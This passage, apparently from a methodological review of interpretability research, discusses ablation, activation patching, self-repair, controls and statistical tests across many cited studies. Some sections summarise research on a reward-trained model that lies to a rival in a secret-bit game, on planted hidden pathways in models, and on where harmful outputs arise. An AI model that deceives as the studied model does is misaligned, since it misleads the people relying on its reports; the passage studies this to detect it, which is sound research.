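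The proportion of failures in the reference set also affects the mean. Suppose a quantity averages 2 when the model succeeds and 6 when it fails. If the model fails on 10% of the reference set, the mean is 2.4, so mean ablation sets the quantity close to its average in successful runs. With equal numbers of successes and failures, the mean is 4. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a study of how models check answers, used a balanced reference set with 50 examples each of errors caught, errors missed, false alarms and correct acceptances, none of them from the test set. According to the paper, the resulting mean is still not a meaningful neutral state.

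Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can do damage. It deletes the information the component carried about the input, and it may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Optimal ablation reduces spoofing by replacing the component's value with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do better, because a random replacement's average loss is an average over constants, none of which gives a lower loss.

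In tests on GPT-2 small with the same kind of prompts about Mary and John, zero ablation of the median component raised the loss nine times as much as optimal ablation did, resample ablation nearly six times as much, and mean ablation three times as much. Most of the increase in loss under the three older methods therefore came from spoofing.

In optimal ablation, Li and Janson define the loss by comparing the ablated model's predictions with the original model's, so a study of failures would count correcting a wrong answer as damage. A researcher could instead choose the constant that gives the most correct answers, but this constant would be a small trained correction that might reduce errors even if the component had nothing to do with them. A fair comparison would fit a constant for each control component in the same way, and fit every constant on the discovery data. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark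 for interpretability methods, follows a similar rule. It starts from the mean, trains the constant on one part of the data and uses another part to decide when to stop training.

According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), a large departure from normal activations can be harmless, or it can activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether the size of the departure distinguishes the two cases. In four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, they planted hidden pathways designed to stay inactive on every ordinary test prompt. Then they replaced internal values to change the models' answers, and checked which changes depended on the planted pathways.

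On a pronoun task, distance from the nearest normal activations identified these cases with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than chance. A better test reran the model with later neurons held within the ranges seen in normal runs that gave the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range. Liu and Chen studied replacements intended to produce a particular answer, but an abnormal pathway could also cause a drop in failures after an ablation.

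### Huang's audit of head ablation

Regardless of these choices, an ablation can fail because the code changes the wrong values. Huang found this error in existing code that ablated heads with a hook, a function that reads or changes values at a chosen point in the network. The hook set a head-sized slice of the attention block's output to zero, but the output projection had already mixed the twelve heads together, so the slice contained contributions from all of them. The correct hook zeroes the head's own values before the projection.

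Huang compared the two hooks on a copying task for GPT-2 small. The prompt lists four common words and repeats the first three, and the model has to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with the two hooks had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five heads with the largest effects did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again did not overlap. To prevent such mistakes, Huang's code checks that the hook changes only the intended slice and that removing it restores the original output exactly.

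The next problem was that accuracy could miss an ablation's effects. GPT-2 small got every problem wrong in a second task, adding two numbers, so its accuracy there could not fall any further (a floor effect). It got 199 of 200 copying examples right (99.5%), but an ablation could make it much less confident without changing any of its answers. The copying task was also a poor test of claims about failures. The model made only one error, so removing a harmful quantity could hardly reduce the failure rate.

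Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change even when accuracy can't. In Xu's study, removing five heads from OLMoE left its accuracy almost unchanged, but the correct name's average lead over the other name fell from 3.95 to 0.95 on the model's internal scale. Log-probability can also change without causing any more failures, so a study of failures should report both accuracy and log-probability.

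Huang measured effects in log-probability, chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying examples, and tested them on another 100. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves (rank correlation 0.974). Ablating one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66. Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected five. The average effect was 0.029 for the first group and 0.051 for the second, and no set in either group had an effect as large as that of the selected heads.

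These controls show that the five heads matter more for copying than other heads do, but the five may matter for every task. To test this, Huang subtracted each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying. The difference averaged 0.139 for the selected heads, so ablating them damaged addition about two thirds as much as copying. Random sets of heads showed a difference at least this large about 8% of the time (p = 0.078). Huang also ran a larger test with 500 examples per task, having committed to report the result whatever it was, and the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274).

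The selected heads in DistilGPT2 passed this test, with a difference of 0.492 (p = 0.001). However, neither model can do the addition task, and a change in the probability of answers that a model never gives is weak evidence about whether its heads support other abilities. A task that the model performs moderately well would be a better comparison.

### Matched controls

A control should match the target in size, type and layer, and a single random draw isn't enough. Xu removed five OLMo 1B heads that attend to the name of the person giving the object, and accuracy fell by 32 points. In the first control, removing five other heads from the same layers raised accuracy by 5 points, which made the selected heads seem uniquely important. Over ten draws, though, the controls lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average (standard deviation 9.3), about a fifth of the drop from removing the selected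 heads.

The layer matters because removing almost any heads from the earliest layers can severely impair a model. On a task of continuing sequences such as the days of the week, removing heads that Xu had selected in OLMo's first layer lowered accuracy by 81 points. Removing random heads from the same layer lowered it by 58 points on average, so most of the loss did not depend on which heads were chosen.

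Suppressing the selected components can have a larger effect than suppressing random ones even when other components are also involved. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) retested the claim that a small set of neurons underlies a model's hallucinations. Suppressing these neurons changed accuracy more than suppressing random ones did. But the selection method had picked single representatives from groups of correlated neurons, and no neuron was selected on all three question-answering datasets. Random neurons are a weak control here because few of them belong to the relevant groups. A stricter control would suppress unselected neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones.

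### Specificity

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied specificity in circuits, which are sets of model parts identified as responsible for a task. They found circuits for six tasks in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 1,000 examples per task. For each example, they ranked the parts by estimated importance and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit contained the parts kept for at least half of the examples. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process each token position separately), and another from individual neurons in the MLP blocks.

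They then removed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 held-out examples. The specificity gap is how much a task's accuracy drops when its own circuit is removed, minus the average drop when another task's circuit is removed. The table shows the average gap in percentage points for two methods of estimating importance, EAP-IG and RelP.

| Circuit and method | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
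| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks were barely specific to their tasks, even though removing them usually did more damage than removing the same number of random parts of the same type. With EAP-IG, for example, two tasks' circuits shared an average of 56% of their combined parts. The neuron circuits were much more specific but less consistent from one example to the next. With EAP-IG, a typical neuron circuit contained about 4% of the neurons that mattered for an individual example, compared with 89% for heads and MLP blocks.

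Zero and mean ablation led to the same conclusions. For the circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.97. This is compatible with Li and Janson's finding that zero ablation does far more damage, because they removed single components and measured the loss. Removing a whole circuit can push accuracy close to its floor with either method, which hides differences in damage. Accuracy can also start near its floor. Li and Subramani found that removing the circuit for true-or-false logic problems had little effect in Gemma 2 2B, but the model's accuracy was only 51% before the removal, and guessing gives 50%.

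Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, required specificity within a single task. They asked whether language models have internal features that detect grammatical errors and make ungrammatical sentences less likely. To find such features, they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Each pair of test sentences had one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and the pairs covered 13 grammatical phenomena. In six models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, they set the features that were most active on the ungrammatical sentences to zero and compared the effect with that of removing random features.

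An error detector should meet three criteria in the same layer. The last column gives the number of the 78 combinations of model and phenomenon that met each criterion in at least one layer, judged by the average effect.

| Criterion | Expected result of the ablation | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Ungrammatical sentences become more likely | 61 |
| F2 | Grammatical sentences hardly change | 19 |
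| F3 | Ungrammatical sentences gain more than grammatical ones | 30 |
| All three | | 4 |

Only one of the four, in GPT-2 small, also passed the significance tests. A researcher who checked only F1 would have concluded that there were error detectors in almost every case. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, the ablation raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and of grammatical sentences by 0.23, so the features seem to affect the probability the model assigns to sentences in general.

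The counts for F3 are unreliable because its formula compares the two sentences after the ablation without subtracting the difference that already existed. For sentences with words such as "ever", which are allowed only in certain contexts, GPT-2 passed with a score of 3.90. Removing random features gave 3.82, so almost all of that score was present before the ablation. Recalculating F3 from the published changes at the layers listed for GPT-2 raises the number of phenomena with a positive average difference from 8 to 12 of the 13, although some differences are tiny. All 13 still fail F2 at those layers, so by Hardy and Padó's standard the features are not specific to errors.

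### Changing an entropy or a rank

An entropy or an effective rank summarises many values, so a researcher can't overwrite it directly. They have to change the underlying values, and different changes can produce the same summary.

Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.70 to the relevant name and 0.10 to each of three other tokens. The entropy of these weights is 0.94 (using natural logarithms). Swapping the name's weight with another token's leaves the entropy at 0.94 but reduces the name's weight to 0.10. Moving all the remaining weight to one of the other tokens, to give 0.70, 0.30, 0 and 0, lowers the entropy to 0.61 and leaves the name's weight at 0.70. If the swap causes errors and the second change has no effect, the errors depend on attention to the name and not on entropy. The usual way to raise entropy is to shrink the differences between the attention scores before converting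 them to weights. This also lowers the name's weight, so it can't show which of the two changes causes the errors.

Effective rank is also difficult to test because it describes the activations for a whole set of inputs. A researcher cannot restore it for a single prompt. Deleting the weakest directions lowers the rank but also deletes whatever those directions encode. Researchers can address this by lowering the rank by the same amount in several ways and checking whether the failure rate changes similarly each time. The permutation control for singular values described earlier uses the same principle.

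Every ablation test needs a manipulation check, which confirms that the intervention changed the intended quantity and little else. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, ran one on five image models. The images belonged to 18 classes, each defined by a layout, a shape and a type of outline. To remove layout, they deleted the direction that best separated the layouts. Probes then mostly failed to detect the layout but could still detect the shape and outline, so the intervention passed the check.

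The classifier that named the 18 classes could still tell layouts apart far better than chance, apparently by using layout information that the probes had missed. Deleting more directions also damaged the other properties. Training a new probe after the deletion is a stronger check, because the new probe can find information that remains in other directions. If the quantity is an entropy or a rank, the researcher can recompute it directly, but still has to check that related quantities, such as the attention given to relevant words, haven't changed.

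### Opposite effects within an average

If an ablation doesn't change the failure rate, other components may have compensated for it, as the next section explains. The ablation may also have corrected some failures and caused others. Suppose a model fails on 40 of 100 questions. An ablation that corrects 15 of those failures and causes 15 new ones leaves the rate at 40%, even though it changed the outcome on 30 questions. Researchers should therefore count the corrected and new failures separately. If the model samples its answers at random, some outcomes will differ between runs even without the ablation, and comparing two such runs shows how many.

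A clear average effect can also be misleading, because it may come from only part of the data. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, gives an example from the task about Mary and John. A feature appeared to matter for the whole task but was involved only in prompts with one order of names. In a second example, a steering vector had a smooth average effect across a dataset, but it moved a substantial fraction of the examples in the opposite direction.

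In the discussion below the note, its author recommends reporting an effect's variance as well as its average, but warns that testing many possible explanations for the variance resembles searching for a significant result. To reduce this risk, a researcher can use the discovery data to find subsets where the ablation seems to help or harm, and then test only those subsets on the held-out data.

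## What an ablation with no effect shows

If an ablation leaves the failure rate unchanged, the quantity may have no influence on the failures, but there are at least five other possible explanations.

| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The quantity has no influence on the failures | Rule out the explanations below |
| A backup carries the same signal | Ablate the quantity and the suspected backup together |
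| Later components offset the loss | Measure what each later component contributes before and after the ablation |
| The intervention missed its target | Recompute the quantity, or train a new probe, after the ablation |
| The metric could not move | Apply an intervention that ought to move it (a positive control) |
| The sample was too small | See whether the confidence interval still includes an effect that would matter |

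If the cause of the failures doesn't change the quantity, as with the name-copying head, the quantity isn't a mediator and no ablation is needed. If the cause does change the quantity, a researcher who claims it isn't a mediator has to show that this change has no effect on the errors, which requires working through the table.

### Self-repair

Networks often keep some of their behaviour after an ablation because other components compensate for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this self-repair after the monster that grew new heads. They gave a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played.

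They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first was how much the layer's output directly adds to the logit of the model's top answer. A logit is the score a token gets before the model converts scores to probabilities. The second was how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its value from another prompt and the later layers can respond. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct contribution, since an ablation also removes input that later layers use, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

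To find out why, they ablated one layer and remeasured the contributions of all the others. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLP blocks that had been lowering the top answer's logit lowered it less after the ablation. The model's developers had trained it without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups.

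Suppose a layer adds 3 to the top answer's logit, a later attention layer adds 0.5, and a later MLP block subtracts 2. After the first layer is ablated, the attention layer adds 1.5 and the MLP block subtracts only 1. If we treat the later components as mediators, the ablation has a direct effect of −3 on the logit, an indirect effect of +2 (+1 through each component), and a total effect of −1. If each later component had restored 1.5 instead, the total effect would have been zero, even though the ablated layer was the largest contributor to the answer.

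### The dose law

Such experiments can't show whether the later components switch on after an ablation or were responding to the ablated component all along, because an ordinary ablation compares only two states. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the strength of the signal instead.

They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) whether factual statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. For each model, they kept only the pairs it answered correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. The outcome they measured was the margin, the average logit of the correct answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's.

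In each model, one or two neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's value with its value from the partner statement reduced the margin by 53–57%, which they describe as the core's share of the total effect. However, swapping the whole statement would reverse the margin, a change of 200%, so the core mediates about 26–28% of the effect by the definitions in the first section.

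They place every value that a researcher might give the core on a single scale. If m is the midpoint between the core's values on the two statements, and Δ is the partner's value minus the statement's own, then setting the core to v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Suppose a neuron's value is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m = 4 and Δ = −4.

| Value given to the neuron on the true statement | Dose λ |
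|---|---|
| 6, its clean value | +1 |
| 4, the midpoint | 0 |
| 2, the opposite-class value | −1 |
| 0, as in zero ablation | −2 |

Zero ablation here gives the true statement a dose of −2, which inserts the opposite signal at twice its natural strength, and the false statement a dose of +2, which strengthens the original signal, so it removes the signal in neither case. Mean ablation gives an average dose of about 0 over a balanced dataset, but individual doses can be extreme when a pair's two values are close together, and the largest in this study was 5.1 in absolute value. Resample ablation from a balanced set gives a dose near −1 if the replacement comes from the opposite class and near +1 if it comes from the same class, so about half of the replacements hardly change the signal.

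To measure a downstream direction's contribution, they set the core to a chosen dose, replaced the direction's activation with its value on the partner statement at the same dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. Most of the directions were the outputs of single neurons. Between λ = +1 and λ = −1, the contribution approximately followed a line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution when the core carries no signal about the verdict, and γ is how strongly the direction responds to the core. They call the direction a counterweight if γ is negative, because it offsets changes in the core, and a relay if γ is positive, because it passes the core's signal on.

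For one neuron in Llama, own was −0.011 and γ was −0.032 on true statements. The neuron lowered the margin by 0.043 at the clean dose and by 0.011 with the core's signal removed, and it raised the margin by 0.021 with the opposite signal. A researcher who saw only the results for the clean dose and the opposite signal might conclude that the intervention had switched the neuron on, although all three results lie on the same straight line.

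Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½, explaining 65–91% of the variance depending on the model. This is good evidence that the response is gradual, but weaker evidence that it is linear. The 68 directions did not have to pass a test of linearity to be counted, and a quadratic curve through the same three doses predicted the contributions at the half doses considerably better. Beyond −1, most responses levelled off.

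Ahmad and colleagues also found that they could partly predict the slope's size from the weights. The better a direction's input weights aligned with the core's output weights, the larger its slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. That supports their claim that the coupling exists before any ablation. But the alignment predicted the direction's clean contribution about equally well, and it doesn't predict the slope's sign.

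Their second test used GPT-2 small and the prompts about Mary and John. The core was two heads that copy the correct name, and the downstream heads were ten others from a published circuit. Seven of the ten followed the law, all with negative slopes, including several that earlier researchers classed as backups. One head, already known for suppressing the token the model is about to predict, had a slope of −0.89, seven times the next largest. The test's ability to separate heads that the core can influence from those it can't was somewhat fragile. When Ahmad and colleagues refitted the lines without the clean dose, one head that the core can't reach passed the test and two that it can reach no longer did.

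### One mechanism or several

According to Ahmad and colleagues, the most systematic earlier study of self-repair, by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda in 2024, concluded that it is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Rushing and Nanda attributed part of it to the rescaling of the residual stream, which amplifies the remaining components when an ablation reduces the stream's norm. They attributed another part to a sparse set of late neurons that counteract an earlier head, and do so less when that head is ablated.

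Ahmad and colleagues argue for one explanation, a response that was already active in the clean model. They found that rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in a neuron's contribution, based on one neuron each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. However, they swapped the core's value, which needn't shorten the stream, and they accept that rescaling matters when researchers delete a component. Their results therefore don't contradict Rushing and Nanda's finding about deletion.

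The evidence for a single explanation also comes from only one true-or-false task, read at one token, and one circuit in GPT-2 small. In the four larger models, the researchers chose directions whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold elsewhere. They can't rule out components that have almost no influence in the clean model and activate only after an ablation. Even if every compensating component followed the line, different circuitry could produce the slope in each component.

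When an ablation has no effect because other parts of the model compensate for it, the implication for mediation depends on how they compensate. Some parts may offset any change in the quantity, natural or artificial, in proportion to its size. If they cancel the effect of an ablation within the normal range, they will also cancel the effect of a similar shift caused by irrelevant text, so the quantity transmits little harm overall. Other parts may act as a backup that activates only when the signal disappears completely. The ablation would then show no effect, but a smaller natural shift might cause errors without activating the backup.

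### Ablating suspected backups together

Suppose two attention heads both carry a distracting signal, and either is enough to cause the error. The model fails on 40% of prompts. Removing either head alone leaves the rate at 40%, but removing both lowers it to 10%. Neither single ablation would reveal this 30-point effect. The matched control for the joint ablation is a random pair of heads from the same layers.

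It is hard to know which components to ablate as a pair. One method, which Ahmad and colleagues attribute to concurrent work by Gong and colleagues, is to remove the main components first and then look for others whose ablation has a larger effect than before. A component whose ablation has an effect only after the first removal may be a backup.

Ahmad and colleagues' results show why single interventions can mislead. In the models with a two-neuron core, changing both neurons moved more of the downstream directions than changing either one, and at low doses the joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects. In GPT-2 small, one of the three heads that didn't follow the law had a weak, curved response to the core. A strong suppressing head had been absorbing most of that response. When the researchers also held the suppressing head fixed, the response became nearly straight and its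 slope went from −0.07 to −0.27.

### Positive controls

A positive control is an intervention that should change the outcome if the method works. It should use the same model, metric and type of intervention as the main test. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, the first section's study of written reasoning, includes controls that worked and one that failed.

The study tests whether a model has settled on an answer when a probe can read that answer from its activations. The probe might instead detect a name the model is about to write. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers trained probes at the token just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, on 353 synthetic puzzles, a probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% by chance. A probe for the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance.

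The low second score could mean that the probe was too weak to find the final answer. As a positive control, the researchers added a representation of the correct answer to the activations and retrained the probe. It scored 97.5% at full signal strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength and 24.9% at a thirtieth. The method could therefore detect a fairly weak signal of this kind, but the model might encode its final answer in some other form.

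The result doesn't hold in every setting. With Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, a probe that reads the whole preceding text exceeded baseline accuracy by 62.8 points for the final answer and 23.0 points for the next option mentioned. The model, task and probe all differed from the earlier setting, and an attempt to vary them separately failed because some of the probes for the next name didn't train properly. The paper treats those cases as missing results, since a probe's failure to learn its task doesn't show that the activations lack the information.

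The failed control was for a steering test on Qwen3.5-4B. The researchers pushed layer-20 activations in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for another candidate. For the positive control, they pushed when the model was about to write its answer, which should have been the easiest point to change it. None of the 400 answers changed. The code was altering the activations, because the same push before wrong candidates changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases. But since the method failed even at the easiest point, a null result elsewhere would not be informative, and the researchers declared the test uninterpretable, as their plan required.

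### Zero counts and the smallest effect of interest

Even if an ablation changes none of the items tested, the true rate of change may not be zero. If each item changes independently with probability p, the probability of no changes in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper limit on the rate after zero changes is about 3/n (the "rule of three"). That limit is about 0.75% for 400 items and about 0.3% for 1,000.

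Whether such a limit is low enough depends on the smallest effect of interest, which the researcher should choose in advance. For example, if irrelevant text adds 30 points to the error rate, they may decide that a quantity matters only if ablating it removes at least 5 of those points. To claim that it doesn't matter, they need a confidence interval for the effect that lies entirely between −5 and +5 points. Equivalence tests at the 5% level usually use a 90% interval, which amounts to testing the effect against each bound separately.

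Suppose that, on 200 questions, an ablation corrects 15 failures and causes 11 new ones. The error rate falls by 2 points, with a 90% interval from −6.2 to +2.2. The change isn't significant, but the interval includes a reduction of more than 5 points, so the null result is inconclusive. With 800 questions and the same proportions, the interval runs from −4.1 to +0.1. The ablation may still have a small effect, but the data now exclude a 5-point reduction.

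In the state-swapping experiment in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, 2 of 397 final answers changed, so the upper limit on the share of answers the swap changes is about 1.6%. If the researchers had chosen 5% beforehand as the smallest share that would matter, the result would have supported a claim that this swap rarely changes the answer. They recommend that a future test have a working positive control, keep activations within their normal range and set that threshold before the run.

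### A rate stuck at zero

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a game in which a model receives a secret bit and must report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained by reward lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which might suggest that the model had stopped representing the truth.

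The training data don't support that reading. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the labels can't determine which of the two the probe learns. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so a probe that tracks the required answer ranks the conversations almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. But it had about twice as much training data, and it may have read a copy of the prompt, which stated the bit.

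Jayabahu then tested whether steering along the second probe's direction would make the model tell rivals the truth. Without steering, it never did, so the test could detect only an increase. At doses of up to 8.6% of the typical length of the residual stream, none of the 1,000 answers in each condition were truthful, which limits any increase to about 0.3 percentage points per condition. Even at 1.35 times that length, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. Steering along the first probe's direction did produce truthful answers at comparable doses, so the rate could rise from zero. The null result is therefore evidence about the second probe's direction at that layer, but it doesn't rule out that the model uses the bit in some other way.

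An ablation in the same study was less informative. Removing the second probe's direction left the model's answers to allies unchanged, but a newly trained probe still recovered the bit perfectly. Removing up to eight directions lowered the new probe's AUROC to about 0.6 at one layer, still above that of probes trained on shuffled labels. Since every ablation left some of the information in place, the unchanged answers can't show that the model doesn't use it.

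Jayabahu also compared reward-trained models with models that had only been instructed to deceive, in eight pairs with matched behaviour. The two groups had similar uncertainty in their answers to rivals, according to an equivalence test with a margin of ±0.05 (mean difference −0.003). The mean difference in the alignment of their probe directions was 0.021, but its 90% interval ran from −0.009 to 0.051, so the test narrowly failed to establish equivalence. Probes trained on conversations with allies had AUROCs of 0.000 in both members of every pair. The equivalence test was undefined for these scores because the differences had no variance, and the ties couldn't show how similar the groups were because every score was at its minimum.

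## Setting the quantity to chosen values: patching and steering

Ablation shows how a model performs without a quantity, but whatever causes the failures usually changes the quantity rather than removing it. If adding irrelevant text to a prompt raises a projection from 2 to 3, setting the projection to zero tests a state that neither prompt produces. A test of mediation has to give the quantity the value it has under the other prompt, so the projection should be set to 2 when the irrelevant text is present or to 3 when it is absent.

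Activation patching sets an internal quantity to a chosen value by copying that value from a run on one input into a run on another. The term "indirect effect" can obscure the difference between patching and ablation, because Mueller and colleagues define it as the change in output when a mediator takes any alternative value, whether from another input, an average or zero. Only a value from a matched input gives a natural effect in Pearl's sense.

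### The three runs

Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, set out the standard procedure:

1. Clean run: give the model the original prompt and save its activations.
2. Corrupted run: give it an altered prompt that makes it fail.
3. Corrupted run with restoration: give it the altered prompt again, but overwrite one component with its value from the clean run.

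Their indirect effect is the probability of the correct answer in the third run minus its probability in the second.

In the first section's invented example, the irrelevant text adds 30 points of error, and restoring the quantity to its clean value removes 15 of them. Those 15 points are the indirect effect measured on the distracted prompt, and the remaining 15 are the direct effect measured with the quantity at its clean value. Measuring the indirect effect on the clean prompt requires a fourth run, which uses that prompt but sets the quantity to its value from the distracted prompt.

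Patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds components that process the language. A study of failures therefore needs pairs of prompts that differ only in the suspected cause. The prompts should also have the same number of tokens, so that each position has a counterpart. If the suspected cause is an added sentence, the researcher can compare it with a harmless sentence of the same length.

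### Why restoring and corrupting disagree

Heimersheim and Nanda describe restoration as a test of whether a clean value is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and corruption of a clean run as a test of whether that value is necessary to maintain it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, uses the same labels. Neither result implies the other. Suppose that irrelevant text disturbs two signals, A and B:

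| The model answers correctly if | Restore only A in the failing run | Corrupt only A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are both intact | Still fails | Fails |
| At least one is intact | Succeeds | Still succeeds |

A component can therefore have the largest effect under one method and none under the other. If the model needs both signals, corrupting either A or B alone has an effect, but restoration has an effect only when the researcher restores both. If either signal is enough, restoring either one alone has an effect, but corruption has an effect only when the researcher corrupts both.

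Restoring a late component also restores what earlier components contributed to it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head alone doesn't bring back the answer, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron does, because its clean value already includes the head's contribution. A large effect in a late layer therefore doesn't show that the failure starts there. When components lie on the same path, each can mediate the same part of the error, so their shares may add up to more than 100%.

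Path patching can separate such components by letting a replacement reach only one chosen later component. It can show, for example, whether A affects the output only through B or acts directly while B adjusts the strength of the signal.

### Causal tracing and model editing

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used restoration to find where language models recall facts. Their method, causal tracing, adds random noise to the vectors that represent the subject of a sentence. In one example, a model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of", and 0.001 with noise added to the subject. They then restored the internal states at one token position, usually in several neighbouring layers at once, and measured how much of the probability returned. The results suggested that early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject are important for recalling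 facts. Meng and colleagues used this finding to choose the single MLP layer whose weights their editing method, ROME, would alter to change a fact.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts where editing works. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each fact at several layers. The correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

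These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more variance to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 points.

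Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows which internal states carry a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change in the weights can override it. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact even though only some do. If the same is true of failures, fixing one by editing a layer doesn't show that it arose there.

### Harmful prompts and spoken questions

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, applied patching to six Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones, such as a request for a tutorial on making a bomb with a request for one on making a book. They ran the harmful prompt with one component set to its value from the harmless run, and measured how much closer this brought the next-token probabilities to those of the harmless run. They calculated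 distance as the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, which can't exceed 2.

Late layers had positive effects, except for the final layer, whose effects were negative. Most attention blocks had effects near zero, while the effects of late MLP blocks reached about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but only 0.01 in Llama-3.2-3B. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that harmful output arises mainly in late MLP blocks.

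The measure doesn't support that conclusion, because it doesn't include the rate of harmful outputs. If a model refuses to explain bombs but agrees to explain books, moving towards the harmless run means moving from refusal to compliance. The effect could also come from the change of topic. In the one prompt pair examined closely, the most probable next token was "calor" before the intervention and "shelter" after it at two of the late layers. Neither token looks like the start of a refusal or a harmful answer.

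The layer results also conflict with the description of the method. Replacing the entire residual stream at every position would have given all later layers exactly the harmless run's state, so the effect would have been equally large at every layer and never negative. The intervention must have replaced less than that. At the finest level, small blocks of neurons had effects of around 0.0001, mostly with no significant peak. The researchers infer that a sparse set of neurons is responsible, but a signal spread over many neurons would fit these results at least as well.

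Modica and colleagues applied causal tracing to SpiritLM, a model built on Llama 2 that accepts both text and speech. They used a speech synthesiser to read factual prompts aloud, located the subject in each recording, and added noise to the corresponding tokens. Across 754 prompts, the traces for written prompts closely resembled those of the original text model. The traces for spoken prompts were much weaker and more diffuse, though still detectable around the subject.

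Modica and colleagues say they can't tell whether the weakness comes from noise introduced by the experiment's controlled conditions or from limitations in the mapping between speech and text tokens. Corrupting the subject may also have had a smaller total effect on spoken questions, leaving less probability to restore. Modica and colleagues report the raw indirect effect. Dividing it by the total effect, as Hase and colleagues do, would allow a fairer comparison.

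### The subspace patching illusion

Patching a whole component copies everything it carries. To test a single direction **v** of length 1, a researcher changes only the projection:

**h**′ = **h** + (p′ − p)**v**

Here **h** is the activation in the current run, p is its projection onto **v**, and p′ is the projection in the other run. Even when both projections come from real inputs, the combined activation may not resemble any that a real input produces.

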